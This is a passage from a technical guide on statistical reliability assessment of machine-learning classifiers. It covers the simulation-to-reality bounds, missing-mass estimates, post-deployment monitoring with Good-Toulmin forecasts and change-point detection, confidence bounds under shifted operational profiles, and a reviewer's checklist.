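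When cells are small, synthetic images must match real ones very closely. A rendered snow scene may look convincing to a person and still differ from a camera image by more than the width of a cell. It then falls in a cell that no real image reaches, and testing that cell provides no direct evidence about the cell containing the camera image. Images from generative models have a similar weakness. In the same robot study, the neural network that compressed and reconstructed the images preserved the important features of the objects but blurred the background.

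Developers can measure the difference by recreating real scenes in the simulator and running the classifier on both versions. Let d be the share of pairs in which the classifier is right on the simulated image but wrong on the real one. Every real failure either also occurs in the simulation or belongs to such a pair, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

If 300 independent pairs include no such pair, d is below about 0.01 with 95% confidence. With a simulated failure rate of 0.005, the real rate would then be at most 0.015. Using this bound for the unobserved cells of the running example would reduce their contribution from 0.0120 to about 0.0002 and the total to 0.0052.

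Each pair requires a real image, so all 300 pairs come from conditions that somebody has already recorded. The simulator may reproduce rain well and still reproduce snow badly. An assessor should therefore ask for at least some pairs from the conditions where the simulation is supposed to replace real data.

A simulator also cannot show how often a condition such as snow occurs, since its operator decides how many snow scenes it produces. The missing-mass estimate should therefore exclude simulated images as well as targeted photographs.

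### Checking the estimate after deployment

Once the system is in use, the assessor can keep counting how many new inputs fall outside the fixed list of observed cells. This requires only a log of the inputs and a program that assigns them to cells; the inputs don't need labels.

If the missing mass is no more than the earlier upper bound of 0.015, an average of at most 15 of the next 1,000 inputs should fall outside the list. Even at exactly 0.015, a count of 25 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. Such a count suggests that the bound was wrong, that use has changed, or that the inputs are not independent, perhaps because the whole fleet drove past the same new roadworks.

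An assessor who adds each new cell to the list as it appears needs a different forecast, because only the first visit to a cell then counts. The standard one is a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

expected number of new cells ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

Here t is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of cells hit once, twice and three times. For 5,000 more inputs, t is 0.5. With 120 cells hit once and 40 hit twice, the first two terms give 60 − 10 = 50 new cells, and later terms typically add only a few. The total is lower than the 60 inputs expected to fall outside the original list because some new cells receive more than one of those inputs. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that, for a new sample no larger than the first, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible.

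A monthly count can hide a sudden change. Suppose a system receives 100 inputs a day, and an average of 1.2 fall outside the list. Three days before the end of the month, a town installs a new type of traffic light, and the average rises to five a day. The monthly total would be about 47 instead of 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But the last three days would have about 15 instead of 3.6, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 such periods. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend pairing a continuously updated estimate of the operational profile with a change-point detector, a statistical test for abrupt shifts in a stream of data.

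Counting inputs in unfamiliar cells does not detect every important change. If customers start driving more at night, and night scenes are already on the list, the count stays the same while the failure rate rises. The assessor therefore also has to re-estimate how often inputs fall in each evaluated cell and recalculate λ_s. Conversely, *Blind-Spot Mass* points out that a test for changes in the data may correctly find none while rare states remain poorly covered.

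New labels can also show that the cells are too large. If a red and a green point turn up 0.003 apart on the Siemens data, the grid needs at least 334 divisions along each axis instead of 250, which raises the number of cells from 62,500 to at least 111,556. The assessor then has to redo the missing-mass estimate on the new grid.

### When use moves away from the test profile

Testers put the computer-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³. The usual way to calculate a confidence bound from such tests assumes that each type of emergency makes up the same share of the tests as of real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out a bound for cases where the test and operational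 profiles differ.

Suppose class i receives a share p_i of inputs in use and has passed n_i tests, with no failures in any class. At confidence 1 − δ, the failure rates λ_i that remain credible satisfy, to a cautious approximation,

Σ n_i λ_i ≤ ln(1/δ)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 3. It works like a budget of failures that the tests could have missed. The worst case spends this budget where a given amount buys the most failures in use, which is the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of inputs. If that class has at least three tests, the bound is

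λ ≤ ln(1/δ) × max(p_i/n_i)

The method also works when the classes are regions of a program's input space, so an assessor can apply it to cells or groups of cells. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest. If use matches the tests, the 95% bound is about 0.001. If a tenth of all use moves from the most common class to the rarest, the bound rises to 0.051, compared with 0.040 from the exact calculation. An older formula gives only 0.0021, about a nineteenth of the exact value, so an assessor should check which formula a report uses.

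The remedy requires few extra tests if testers run them in advance. With 300 extra failure-free tests in the rarest class, moving a tenth of use into any one class multiplies the original bound by at most 2.3. With 300 extra such tests in every class, the original bound still holds after any such shift.

The budget calculation also covers use that moves into cells that testing never reached. A class with no tests has n_i = 0, so a failure rate of 1 there uses none of the budget, and the worst case adds the class's whole share of use to the bound. If 1.2% of use in the example moves from the most common class to a sixth class without tests, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.013. Counting unverified probability as failure gives the same result, but here it follows from the confidence calculation rather than from a rule the assessor chose.

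To bring the bound back to 0.001, the testers need 36 failure-free tests in the new class, since 36/0.012 equals the 3,000 tests behind the original bound. The tests must represent how inputs in that class occur. Collecting 36 such inputs at random would take about 3,000 new inputs from use, and somebody would have to label them.

The method applies only if no test has failed. The classifier in the running example has a measured failure rate of 0.002, so its assessor would need a version that allows for failures.

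### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| Does the failure rate cover all use or only use inside the ODD? | The assessment gives one figure and no value for the out-of-domain share. |
| When did the assessor fix the cell size, and why that size? | The cells grew after the first count, or they are wider than the smallest distance between differently labelled points. |
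| Where do the inputs behind the missing-mass estimate come from? | They include consecutive video frames, class-balanced data, simulated scenes or photographs of chosen conditions. |
| What failure rate did the assessor give to unobserved cells? | The classifier supplied its own labels, or the weights of the tested cells add up to 1 without an explanation. |
| Would the decision change if all unverified inputs failed? | The assessment contains a narrow confidence interval but no worst-case total. |
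| What keeps the system inside its ODD, and how often does that fail? | The only safeguard is the manual, or the miss rate comes from outliers that the developers picked. |
| How did the developers validate simulated data? | They say that the images look realistic but have not compared the classifier's answers on matching real scenes. |
| Which observation in use would make the assessor withdraw the figure? | Nobody counts inputs in unfamiliar cells, or nobody set a limit before deployment. |
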